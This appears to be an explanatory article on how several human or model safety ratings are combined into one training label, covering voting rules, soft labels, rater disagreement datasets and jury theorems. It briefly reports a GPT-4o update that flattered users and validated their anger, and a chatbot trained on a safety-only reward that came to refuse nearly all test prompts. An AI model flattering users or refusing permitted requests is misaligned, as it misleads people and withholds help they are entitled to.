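# Aggregating diverse safety ratings into a training label

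## How several ratings become one label

Companies that build chatbots use raters, who are people or sometimes other AI models, to judge how harmful a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation seems. Single judgments are unreliable, so developers usually collect several for each item. Raters often disagree, but most training methods expect one target per item, so developers have to choose an aggregation rule, which turns several ratings into one target. The common choices are a majority vote for yes-or-no labels and an average for graded scales, as Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024).

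The rule for combining several ratings into one label helps determine which requests the finished model will answer or refuse. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling as one of several points in a model's development where people with a stake in the result may want different things.

### Ten scores for one answer

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a three-day water fast went well and asks how to extend the next one to ten days. The chatbot gives a day-by-day plan and adds one line advising the user to see a doctor first. Ten raters score this answer from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe). Their scores, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4.

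The most common score (the mode) is 0, the middle of the sorted list (the median) is 1, and the mean is 1.5, which no rater gave. To get a safe-or-unsafe label, the developer also has to pick a cut-off.

| Procedure | Score | If 2 or more is unsafe | If 1 or more is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 | safe | safe |
| Median | 1 | safe | unsafe |
| Mean | 1.5 | safe | unsafe |
| Majority vote | – | safe, 7 to 3 | unsafe, 6 to 4 |
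| One flag decides | – | unsafe | unsafe |

Moving the cut-off reverses the majority vote even though the ratings stay the same. The mode stays at "safe" even when six of the ten raters flag the answer, because those six split between 1 and 4, while the other four all give 0, making it the most common rating.

Many datasets also have only three to five ratings per item, not ten. If the developer had drawn three of these ten raters at random, the majority label at the higher cut-off would have been "unsafe" in 22 of the 120 possible draws (18%). At the lower cut-off, it would have been "safe" in a third of them.

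The rating format also affects the label. With a binary safe/unsafe flag, each rater applies their own cut-off, and the data don't record severity. A graded scale records severity but assumes that one person's 4 means roughly what another's does. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, such as the fasting plan and a flat refusal. This ranks the answers but doesn't set a threshold for safety, so the preferred answer may still be unsafe. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, add that comparisons tend to favour assertive answers and obscure differences that absolute ratings preserve.

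### From label to behaviour

A hard label names a single class, such as "unsafe". A soft label records the share of raters who chose each class, so at the higher cut-off the fasting plan is labelled 30% unsafe and 70% safe. Developers use these labels to train two kinds of model.

A safety classifier, often called a guard model, sorts prompts or answers into safe and unsafe. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built one. Twelve raters labelled conversations, with at least three rating each, and agreed about 74% of the time. A majority vote set one safe-or-unsafe label per conversation. The raters' "unsafe" votes didn't show whether the user or the chatbot was at fault, so three language models then judged the chatbot's response separately. A majority of the models decided whether the response was safe, but a harm category was added if any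 one of them listed it. The team then fine-tuned a small language model on the results.

Some developers preserve some of the raters' disagreement in the label. Ghosh and colleagues offered their raters a "Needs Caution" option, which a developer can later treat as either safe or unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a finer scheme that uses three guard models as raters. It maps the twelve possible combinations of their votes to five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", and reserves the two core levels for unanimous votes.

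The other kind is a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes discarding ratings in several steps before training a reward model. Three to five raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other, dropped the item if even those lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average of the rest to a whole number. They did not train the reward model on items that rounded to 0. The team had already filtered out potentially unsafe items, so this is evidence about general practice, not safety labels in particular. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, also kept only the three ratings most in agreement. Keeping the three closest ratings gives no unique result for the fasting plan,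 because three zeros agree perfectly, and so do three ones and three fours.

Reward models built from comparisons usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. If seven raters in ten prefer the fasting plan to a refusal, the fitted difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 in the plan's favour. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution of the standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. Under that solution, training multiplies the odds of the plan against the refusal by e^(β × 0.85), where β is the weight the developer gives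 to high scores relative to the drift penalty. The odds rise 2.3-fold at β = 1 and about 4,800-fold at β = 10, which makes the chatbot almost certain to give the plan rather than the refusal, although three raters in ten preferred the refusal. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during reinforcement learning.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) come close to isolating how much labels change a real model's behavior. They trained versions of one model on the same pairs of answers, using two sets of machine-made labels, and measured refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refused 40.8% of these prompts with one set of labels and about three percentage points more with the other. Refusals of toxic prompts did not detectably differ.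 The effect is modest and the comparison exploratory, though the training set held only 465 pairs.

Refusal rates change much more when a safety label is the only reward. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training a small chatbot using a guard model with a third class, "controversial". An answer earned 1 if the guard model called it safe and 0 otherwise, so controversial answers counted as failures. The chatbot's refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When training also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%. The missing helpfulness reward probably explains most of the increase, and the treatment of controversial answers less of it. Still, this kind of training pushes a chatbot to avoid any answer that the label counts as a failure.

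User feedback can do the same kind of damage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal. It began withdrawing the update after three days.

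### Why the raters disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trace annotator disagreement to error, unclear guidelines and differences in values. Any of these could have produced the three ratings of 4 on the fasting plan.

The three raters may have made a mistake, perhaps by scoring the user's dangerous wish instead of the chatbot's answer. Oesterling and colleagues found this confusion in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that a large and varied pool of people rated for safety. Some raters flagged conversations in which the user wrote something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. The remedy is better training and quality control. Until those take effect, a rule that ignores the 4s, such as the median, gives the right label.

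Raters may disagree because the guideline is incomplete. For example, it might prohibit "medical advice likely to cause injury" without specifying whether telling the user to see a doctor is a sufficient safeguard. Raters who think it is give 0, and raters who think it isn't give 4. Any aggregation rule would only combine the raters' guesses, so the developer has to rewrite the guideline and collect new ratings.

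The third possibility is that all ten raters understood the task but disagree because some believe adults may take risks with their own bodies, while others are thinking of a reader with an eating disorder. More training won't resolve this disagreement, and hiring specialists probably won't either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreements among experts rating the safety of AI in mental health care to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot resolve. If the ten raters are divided for this kind of reason, ignoring the 4s means taking one side of a moral dispute and recording the result as a measurement.

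The right rule therefore depends on why raters disagree, which the scores alone don't reveal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts with three raters each, acknowledges that a 2-to-1 split could come from one person misreading the post or from a real difference in where people draw the line. These causes also overlap. As Oesterling and colleagues note, clarifying a guideline often requires a moral choice. For example, deciding that the doctor's line is enough means siding with the raters who gave zeros.

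### What a label is a label of

The choice of rule depends on what raters are thought to provide, and there are two views. On the older one, every item has a true label and each rating is a noisy measurement of it. The case for this view is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Many safety questions have factual answers. Whether a ten-day fast endangers life, for example, is a medical matter. Where the facts don't settle a question, a developer can write down one policy and ask raters to apply it, so that the true label is whatever the policy implies. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive labelling and tested it on 200 Twitter posts. Twenty people with detailed guidelines on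 hate speech agreed 94% of the time, against 74% for twenty people asked for their personal feeling. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 for the first group and 0.20 for the second. Outsiders can also object to a written policy, and disagreement between raters shows that either a rater made a mistake or the guideline needs work. Current guard-model data still follow this approach. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stable team of 20 to 30 raters who trained, passed an exam and worked under repeated audits to produce "gold-standard" labels.

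On the other view, the spread of judgments is itself the information to be learned, as in an opinion poll. Its defenders observe that most disagreement isn't error. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two general preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. A rater far from the average may even be the best informed. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of someone from an affected community who knows the context of a post, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgment. There is also a practical reason to keep every rating, since a developer who stores all ten scores can compute any single label later but can't recover the three 4s from a stored "safe". Reward models can lose this information too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that standard single-score reward models assign similar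 rewards whether raters agreed or split. Xu and colleagues go furthest and treat preserving disagreement as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title). For cases that require a single decision, they point to courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissent beside it.

Neither view requires a particular label format. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) assume a single true label but train on soft labels to record uncertainty. Under that assumption, "30% unsafe" means a 30% chance that the fasting plan is unsafe, and the figure should move towards 0 or 100% as more raters are added. Under the other view, it means that 30% of people find the plan unsafe, and the figure should settle at the share in the population.

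Each view also has drawbacks. High agreement under detailed guidelines shows that people can apply a policy consistently, but it isn't evidence that the policy is right. The guidelines also have to be detailed. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a third group that got only a short definition of hate speech agreed no more than the people going by personal feeling. The same team estimates that recording the spread of opinion properly takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Disagreement, the usual sign of bad work, also becomes unreliable because it can come from either a careless rater or a dissenting one. Fleisig and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle and suggest mixing in control items so clear-cut that no attentive person could disagree about them.

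### Four demands on a rule

Whichever view a developer takes, the rule should minimise how much welfare the people who live with the model's behaviour lose compared with the best available label. A 7-to-3 vote counts only the raters on each side, so it ignores that the three saw severe harm. The rule should also give minority judgments some weight, especially when the minority would bear the harm. It should withstand both careless raters, whose answers don't depend on the item, and strategic raters, who exaggerate to pull the result their way. If one of the four zeros became a 4, the mean would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, but the median would stay at 1. Finally, the rule should keep information that a classifier or reward model can learn from. Labelling the fasting plan only "safe" puts it in the same class as a muffin recipe that all ten raters scored 0.

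Giving weight to minority judgments conflicts with limiting the effect of careless ratings. If a single flag is enough to label an item unsafe, one rater who disagrees with all the others can decide the label, even if that rater clicked at random.

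## How much raters disagree about safety

Safety datasets usually have three to five ratings per item, which is too few to tell whether one unusual rating is a fluke or reflects the view of a sizeable minority. Researchers have built a few datasets with dozens of ratings per item, and in one case more than a hundred. These give the best measurements so far of how much people disagree about safety.

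### A hundred raters on the same conversations

DICES, the set of chatbot conversations in which some raters judged the user instead of the chatbot, is the case with more than a hundred raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one of the dataset's two parts, 123 US raters each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

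Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Without a "yes", a single "unsure" made it "unsure". Just over 60% of the 36,400 verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Two raters who both gave an "unsafe" verdict may have objected to different things, so the overall verdicts hide some disagreement.

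Each conversation also has an expert label, which one trust and safety specialist assigned and a pool of five checked. The crowd's majority differed from the expert label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The team had aimed for a sample with about equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the expert labels also split evenly, the crowd's majority said "safe" for about three in five of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

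When experts and ordinary raters disagree, either may be wrong. The experts write the raters' guidelines, so they know what the policy prohibits, while an ordinary rater can easily miss a violation such as a chatbot promoting a brand, which DICES counts as unsafe. But an expert label reflects one company's policy, and if most of 104 people see nothing unsafe in a reply, that policy may be stricter than users want. The 30% can't be due to raters judging the user instead of the chatbot, because that mistake produces too many flags, not too few.

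Some of the gap comes from the majority rule. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters flagged still counts as "safe" for the crowd. A lower threshold would change some of those verdicts to "unsafe", matching the experts, but it would also produce more cases where only the crowd objects.

### Differences between groups

In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. This difference can decide the label. A majority of five random raters would call the reply unsafe 84% of the time if each flagged it at the Black raters' rate, but only 25%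 of the time at the White raters' rate.

Gaps this wide aren't typical. The same team fitted a statistical model to data from 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, including the other part of DICES, whose raters came from India and the US. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to flag a conversation, while an East Asian woman's odds of flagging one were about half a White man's. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would flag a conversation rose from 20% for benign content to 53% for extreme content, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the estimate for them is uncertain. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself about the direction.

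Most disagreement occurs within demographic groups. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured agreement on the 350 conversations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.193 among Black raters and 0.181 between Black raters and everyone else. The figures were similarly low for other racial groups, for men and women, and for age groups. White men were an exception, agreeing noticeably more with each other (0.218) than with everyone else (0.173). They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. Asian women agreed even less with each other (0.073) than with everyone else (0.134). A developer therefore can't capture the views of Asian women by recruiting one, because they agreed so little on these conversations.

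The choice of measure also affects which group appears to agree most. White raters had one of the lowest alphas of any racial group, but Aroyo and colleagues found that White raters agreed the most when measured by the share who picked their group's most popular answer. Agreement raises alpha less when one answer is very common, and White men in particular mostly answered "safe".

### Images and their prompts

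*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, which produced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The team recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rated about 50 images for harm on a five-point scale, which gave about 32 ratings per image. Alpha was 0.24, but the team had picked images on which earlier raters were split, so agreement on ordinary images is probably higher.

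Average differences between groups were small. If a woman and a man rate the same image, the chance that the woman gives the higher harm score is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance that a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater is 0.57. For a Gen Z rater compared with a Gen X rater, it is 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. These figures are for how harmful the raters themselves found the image. When they judged how harmful other people would find it, the gender figure fell to 0.52 and the ethnicity figure to 0.53, so the amount of disagreement a developer sees depends partly on how the question is worded.

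Small average differences can still change labels. The team repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores and applied a cut-off. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images that the other panels passed, or about 5 to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category.

In DICES the experts were stricter than the crowd, but in DIVE the trained raters look more lenient. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image, and by majority vote they called 24% of the images unsafe. They missed many images that the diverse pool found harmful, especially in the bias category. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the team prioritized images that the original submitter had called unsafe and most of the policy raters had called safe.

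### Relabelling borderline prompts

Disagreement also shows up when new people relabel an existing dataset. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. Six university students rated the prompts on a four-point scale without seeing the original labels, and the team then reduced the ratings to safe or harmful. The binary label changed for 27.5% of the prompts, with about 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

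The team kept only prompts to which three classifiers, which it had trained on part of WildGuardMix, gave on average a 35 to 65% chance of being harmful, so this result doesn't mean that more than a quarter of the whole dataset is mislabelled. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that the writer had disguised the request, for example as fiction. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues think that such disguises cause more errors in automated labelling than in human labelling.

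The students also disagreed with each other. On prompts that several of them rated, Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students gave different labels about 22% of the time, which isn't far below 27.5%. The true figure may be higher, because the students could set aside prompts they found too ambiguous. Much of the relabelling may therefore reflect how hard the prompts were rather than errors in the original labels. Still, the new labels seem slightly better. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, a classifier trained on them scored 0.811 on separate test sets, against 0.800 with the old labels.

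### How many raters a label needs

A small panel's label depends partly on chance, as the draws of three from the ten raters showed. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would flag the fasting plan. If a developer picks *k* potential raters at random, the share who flag it has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / *k*). The table gives this error for three panel sizes and the chance that most of the panel flags the plan even though most potential raters wouldn't. Ties count as safe.

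| Raters | Standard error if 30% would flag | "Unsafe" majority if 30% would flag | "Unsafe" majority if 45% would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 22% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 5% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.05 | under 0.01% | 13% |

When opinion is clearly on one side, a soft label needs many more raters than a hard label. Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and if 30% of all raters would flag the plan, all three would call it safe about a third of the time. The three flags out of ten in the worked example are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 60% (a 95% confidence interval). Estimating a 30% share to within ten percentage points takes about 80 raters, in line with the dozens or hundreds that Röttger and colleagues recommend.

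Hard labels need fewer ratings because the developer only needs to know which side of the cut-off the share falls on. When opinion is nearly even, though, a hundred raters may not be enough to settle this. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) studied conversations designed to provoke a chatbot and reports that about a quarter of them drew similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, with 15 to 25 on each side. For these conversations, the majority label from three raters is close to random.

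The calculation also assumes that the panel is a random sample of the people whose views matter. If it isn't, adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share. For example, a panel of a hundred would almost always pass the lynching-tree reply if its members flagged at the White raters' rate, and almost always reject it if they flagged at the Black raters' rate.

### More items or more raters

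Ratings cost money, so a developer who wants more raters per item usually has to have fewer items rated. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance between raters per item and number of items when the ratings are used to compare two models.

They ran a simulation, fitting a statistical distribution to each of five datasets, including DICES, and using it to generate new items, each with its own split of opinion. For each item, they drew both a panel of raters and model A's answers from that split. Model B's answers came from a version of the split with random noise mixed in, so model A was better by design. The team then checked which combinations of the number of items and raters per item let a statistical test detect this difference. The total number of ratings ranged from 100 to 50,000,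 with between 1 and 500 raters per item.

The best split between more conversations and more raters per conversation depended on how the team scored the models. One score was how often a model's most common answer matched the raters' most common answer. With settings based on DICES and 30% noise, 1,000 ratings were enough for a reliable test on this score, with one rater on each of 1,000 conversations. Larger panels made the test less reliable because they shrank the difference between the models. With more answers per conversation, the weaker model's most common answer also tended to match the raters'. When the score compared the full spread of answers, 500 ratings were enough, but the best result came from 80 raters per conversation.

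Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise developers who only care about the majority vote to add items, and those who care about the range of opinion to add raters, often more than ten per item. They think the usual three to five raters are often too few, and found that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well between items and raters.

With 80 raters per conversation, the budget of 500 ratings covers only about six conversations. Six may be enough to show that one simulated model is better than another, but they can't cover self-harm, weapons, hate speech, medical advice and the other topics a safety test has to include. The team also hasn't checked the results on newly collected ratings.

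The simulation also treats every rating as independent, whereas in real datasets the same person usually rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by resampling real DICES raters along with their ratings of every selected conversation. For a score based on the spread of answers, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the most they tried. Majority-vote accuracy now needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, so the advice to collect more items rather than more raters per item failed on this dataset. The advice did hold for a set of social media comments, where one rating per comment was still best for accuracy.

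An earlier paper, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. That comparison used at most two ratings per document, so it doesn't conflict with the case for panels of ten or more raters.

All these results concern test data. For training data, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites older work that recommends a single rating on as many items as possible. This can work because a model learns from many similar items. If a thousand answers resemble the fasting plan and each gets one rating, about 300 will be labeled "unsafe", and a classifier can learn the 30% rate from the thousand labels. But the ratings would not show how divided people were about any particular answer.

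### What the ratings show about causes

Large panels can show that carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassigned the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated agreement within each group. Agreement within some of the real groups, such as White men and Latina women, was higher than in nearly all the random reassignments, which wouldn't happen if raters were clicking at random.

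A difference between groups doesn't show what caused it. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the lynching-tree reply because of the history of racist violence in the US, but some of the other raters may not have recognised the reference. The ratings fit both explanations, and a short briefing would help only if those raters had missed the reference. The cause of the gap between experts and the crowd is also unclear, because Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the demographics of their policy raters and so couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of personal background.

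Disagreement can be meaningful even when the groups don't differ. The three people who gave the fasting plan a 4 might all have had an eating disorder, which a form asking only for age, gender and ethnicity wouldn't record. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and unclear items.

Other kinds of data can help explain why raters disagree. DIVE includes 5,372 comments, about one for every six ratings, in which raters could explain their scores. Oesterling and colleagues instead train models to infer the rule each rater seems to follow. A simpler method is to ask people to rate the same item twice. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* describes such a check on 19 raters. Someone who gives the fasting plan a 0 one week and a 4 the next is probably guessing or not paying attention, while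 a 4 both times shows a stable opinion, although the rater may have misread the guideline the same way twice.

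## What each rule computes

Each of the usual aggregation rules picks the target with the smallest total penalty, or loss, across the ratings. The rules differ in how they calculate the loss for a target that doesn't match a rating. Training a model also minimises a loss, so a developer who chooses a training loss also chooses an aggregation rule, perhaps without meaning to.

### The penalty behind each rule

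The crudest penalty is 0-1 loss, which adds 1 for every rater whose score differs from the target, however large the gap. For the fasting plan, a target of 0 differs from six of the ten scores, while a target of 1 or 4 differs from seven, so 0 has the lowest loss. This rule gives the mode, which for yes-or-no labels is the majority vote.

Absolute loss adds up the distances between the target and each score. Suppose the target starts at 0 and moves up. Until it reaches 1, each small step takes it further from four scores and closer to six, so the total falls. Past 1, each step takes it further from seven scores and closer to three, so the total rises. The lowest point is therefore 1, the median. The same argument works for any set of scores, because the total stops falling once at least half of them lie at or below the target.

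Squared loss adds up the squared distances from the target to the scores, Σ(x − t)², where x is a score and t is the target. Its slope with respect to t is −2Σ(x − t), which is zero when the total distance to the scores above the target equals the total distance to those below. That happens at the mean, 15/10 = 1.5.

Tilted absolute loss penalizes errors more in one direction than the other. Suppose each point by which the target understates a rater's score adds 0.8 to the loss, and each point by which it overstates one adds 0.2. Between 1 and 4, raising the target by one point adds 0.2 for each of the seven lower scores but subtracts 0.8 for each of the three higher ones, so the total loss keeps falling until the target reaches 4. In general, a weight of τ on understatement and 1 − τ on overstatement gives the τ-quantile, the score that a share τ of the ratings don't exceed. For the fasting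 plan, any τ above 0.7 gives a target of 4.

| Loss | Total at 0 | Total at 1 | Total at 1.5 | Total at 4 | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 (mode) |
| Absolute | 15 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 1 (median) |
| Squared | 51 | 31 | 28.5 | 91 | 1.5 (mean) |
| Tilted, 0.8 to 0.2 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 (80% quantile) |

Tilted loss also explains quota rules, which label an item unsafe once a fixed share of raters flag it. At the higher cut-off, three raters flag the fasting plan and seven don't. With the same weights, the loss is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for "safe" and 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 for "unsafe", so the label is "unsafe". If a missed harm has *c* times the weight of a false alarm, "unsafe" has the lower loss whenever more than 1/(1 + *c*) of the raters flag the item. A developer who sets a quota of 20% is therefore acting as if a missed harm were four times as bad as a false alarm.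 Taking a majority vote amounts to weighting them equally.

The mean also depends on how far apart the grades are, which the raters never stated. If the developer had numbered the top grade 10 instead of 4, the mean would rise from 1.5 to 3.3, while the median would stay at 1 and the mode at 0. The median depends on the order of the grades but not their spacing, and the mode depends on neither.

### Leaving the ratings separate

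Cross-entropy loss gives the full distribution of ratings. The target is a set of probabilities, and the penalty for each rating is the negative natural log of the probability the target assigned to it. With three flags in ten, the average penalty is −0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the target's probability of "unsafe". Its slope, −0.3/*q* + 0.7/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.3, so the best target is the soft label, 30% unsafe. On the five-point scale, the same calculation gives 40% to a score of 0, 30% each to 1 and 4, and nothing to 2 and 3.

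A developer might prefer not to aggregate the ratings and instead train a classifier on ten copies of the fasting plan, seven labelled "safe" and three "unsafe". The total loss on these copies is −3 ln *q* − 7 ln(1 − *q*), exactly ten times the loss on one copy with the soft label. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't move its minimum, so the two procedures have the same optimum, however limited the classifier is. Keeping the ratings separate therefore amounts to choosing the soft-label rule, which targets the share of raters who chose "unsafe".

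When ratings are kept separate, an item with ten ratings counts ten times as much in training as an item with one, unless the developer corrects for this. With a single hard label of "safe", by contrast, the loss is −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the classifier's predicted probability of "unsafe". This loss keeps falling until *q* reaches 0, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty and can worsen its calibration.

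Squared loss, like cross-entropy, leads to the same model whether training uses the ten separate scores or their mean. For the fasting plan, the total loss is 10(t − 1.5)² + 28.5, and the 28.5 doesn't depend on t. With absolute loss, training on all ten scores can give a different model from training on their median if the model is too simple to fit every item exactly.

### The case for the majority

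The classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a majority vote between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With eleven raters, the majority is right 92% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

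If each rater is right only 30% of the time, the majority of five raters is right 16.3% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. This can happen in safety work when most people would miss a violation, as with the brand promotions in DICES.

How much to trust a majority depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*), where *p* is the probability that each rater is right and *d* is the number of votes by which the majority leads. At *p* = 0.7, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time, but a 3–2 vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than asking one rater.

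The fasting plan's 7-to-3 vote has a margin of four, which gives 96.7%. If "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the plan is unsafe would be about 3%, not the 30% in the soft label. A developer who believes each item has one true label therefore can't treat the share of flags as the probability of harm.

These calculations depend on raters making independent errors, which is hard to get when the raters are AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the models' majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would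 have been right about 94% of the time.

The models made many of the same mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and three would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%. Weighting the models by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rates.

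The task wasn't about safety, and Kohli drew a third of the items from the ones people disagreed on most, where the "correct" answer is debatable. Still, several safety datasets use small panels of models as raters, and the jury theorem gives little reason to trust their majority.

The theorem also assumes that an objectively correct answer exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. If the raters disagree about values, majority vote has to be justified by its fairness instead. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that for two options, majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. The second condition is the doubtful one for safety labels, because "safe" and "unsafe" are not interchangeable. Dropping that condition leads to the quota rules.

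### The case for the median

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a voting method in which voters grade each candidate on a common scale and the candidate's result is the median grade. The argument for it is that no majority wants a different result. Seven of the ten raters gave the fasting plan a 1 or less, so they would vote against raising its grade above 1. Six gave it a 1 or more, so they would vote against lowering it. The mean doesn't have this property, because it is 1.5 here and the same seven raters would vote to lower it.

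On a five-point scale, many items have the same median. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists majority judgment among ways to rank AI models and notes that this method breaks such ties with a "majority-gauge", which compares the share of grades above the median with the share below. The fasting plan has 30% above and 40% below, so it counts as a low 1. An answer with seven 1s and three 4s has 30% above and none below, so it counts as a high 1 and ranks as more harmful. A developer who stores only the median loses that difference. The median would also stay the same if the three 4s were 2s, which matters a great deal if those three raters had noticed a real danger.

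### Which ratings to combine first

A developer who wants a yes-or-no label from graded scores can apply the cut-off before or after combining them. The order doesn't matter for the median with an odd number of raters, because the median reaches the cut-off exactly when most of the scores do. It can matter for the mean. At a cut-off of 1.5, averaging first labels the fasting plan unsafe, because its mean score is 1.5. Applying the cut-off to each rater's score first and then taking the majority labels it safe, by 7 to 3.

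The problem is worse when each rater answers several questions about an item. For example, three raters might check a response for three kinds of harm and each find a different kind.

| | Physical harm | Misinformation | Bias | Rater's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no | unsafe |
| Rater 3 | no | no | yes | unsafe |
| Majority | no | no | no | **unsafe** |

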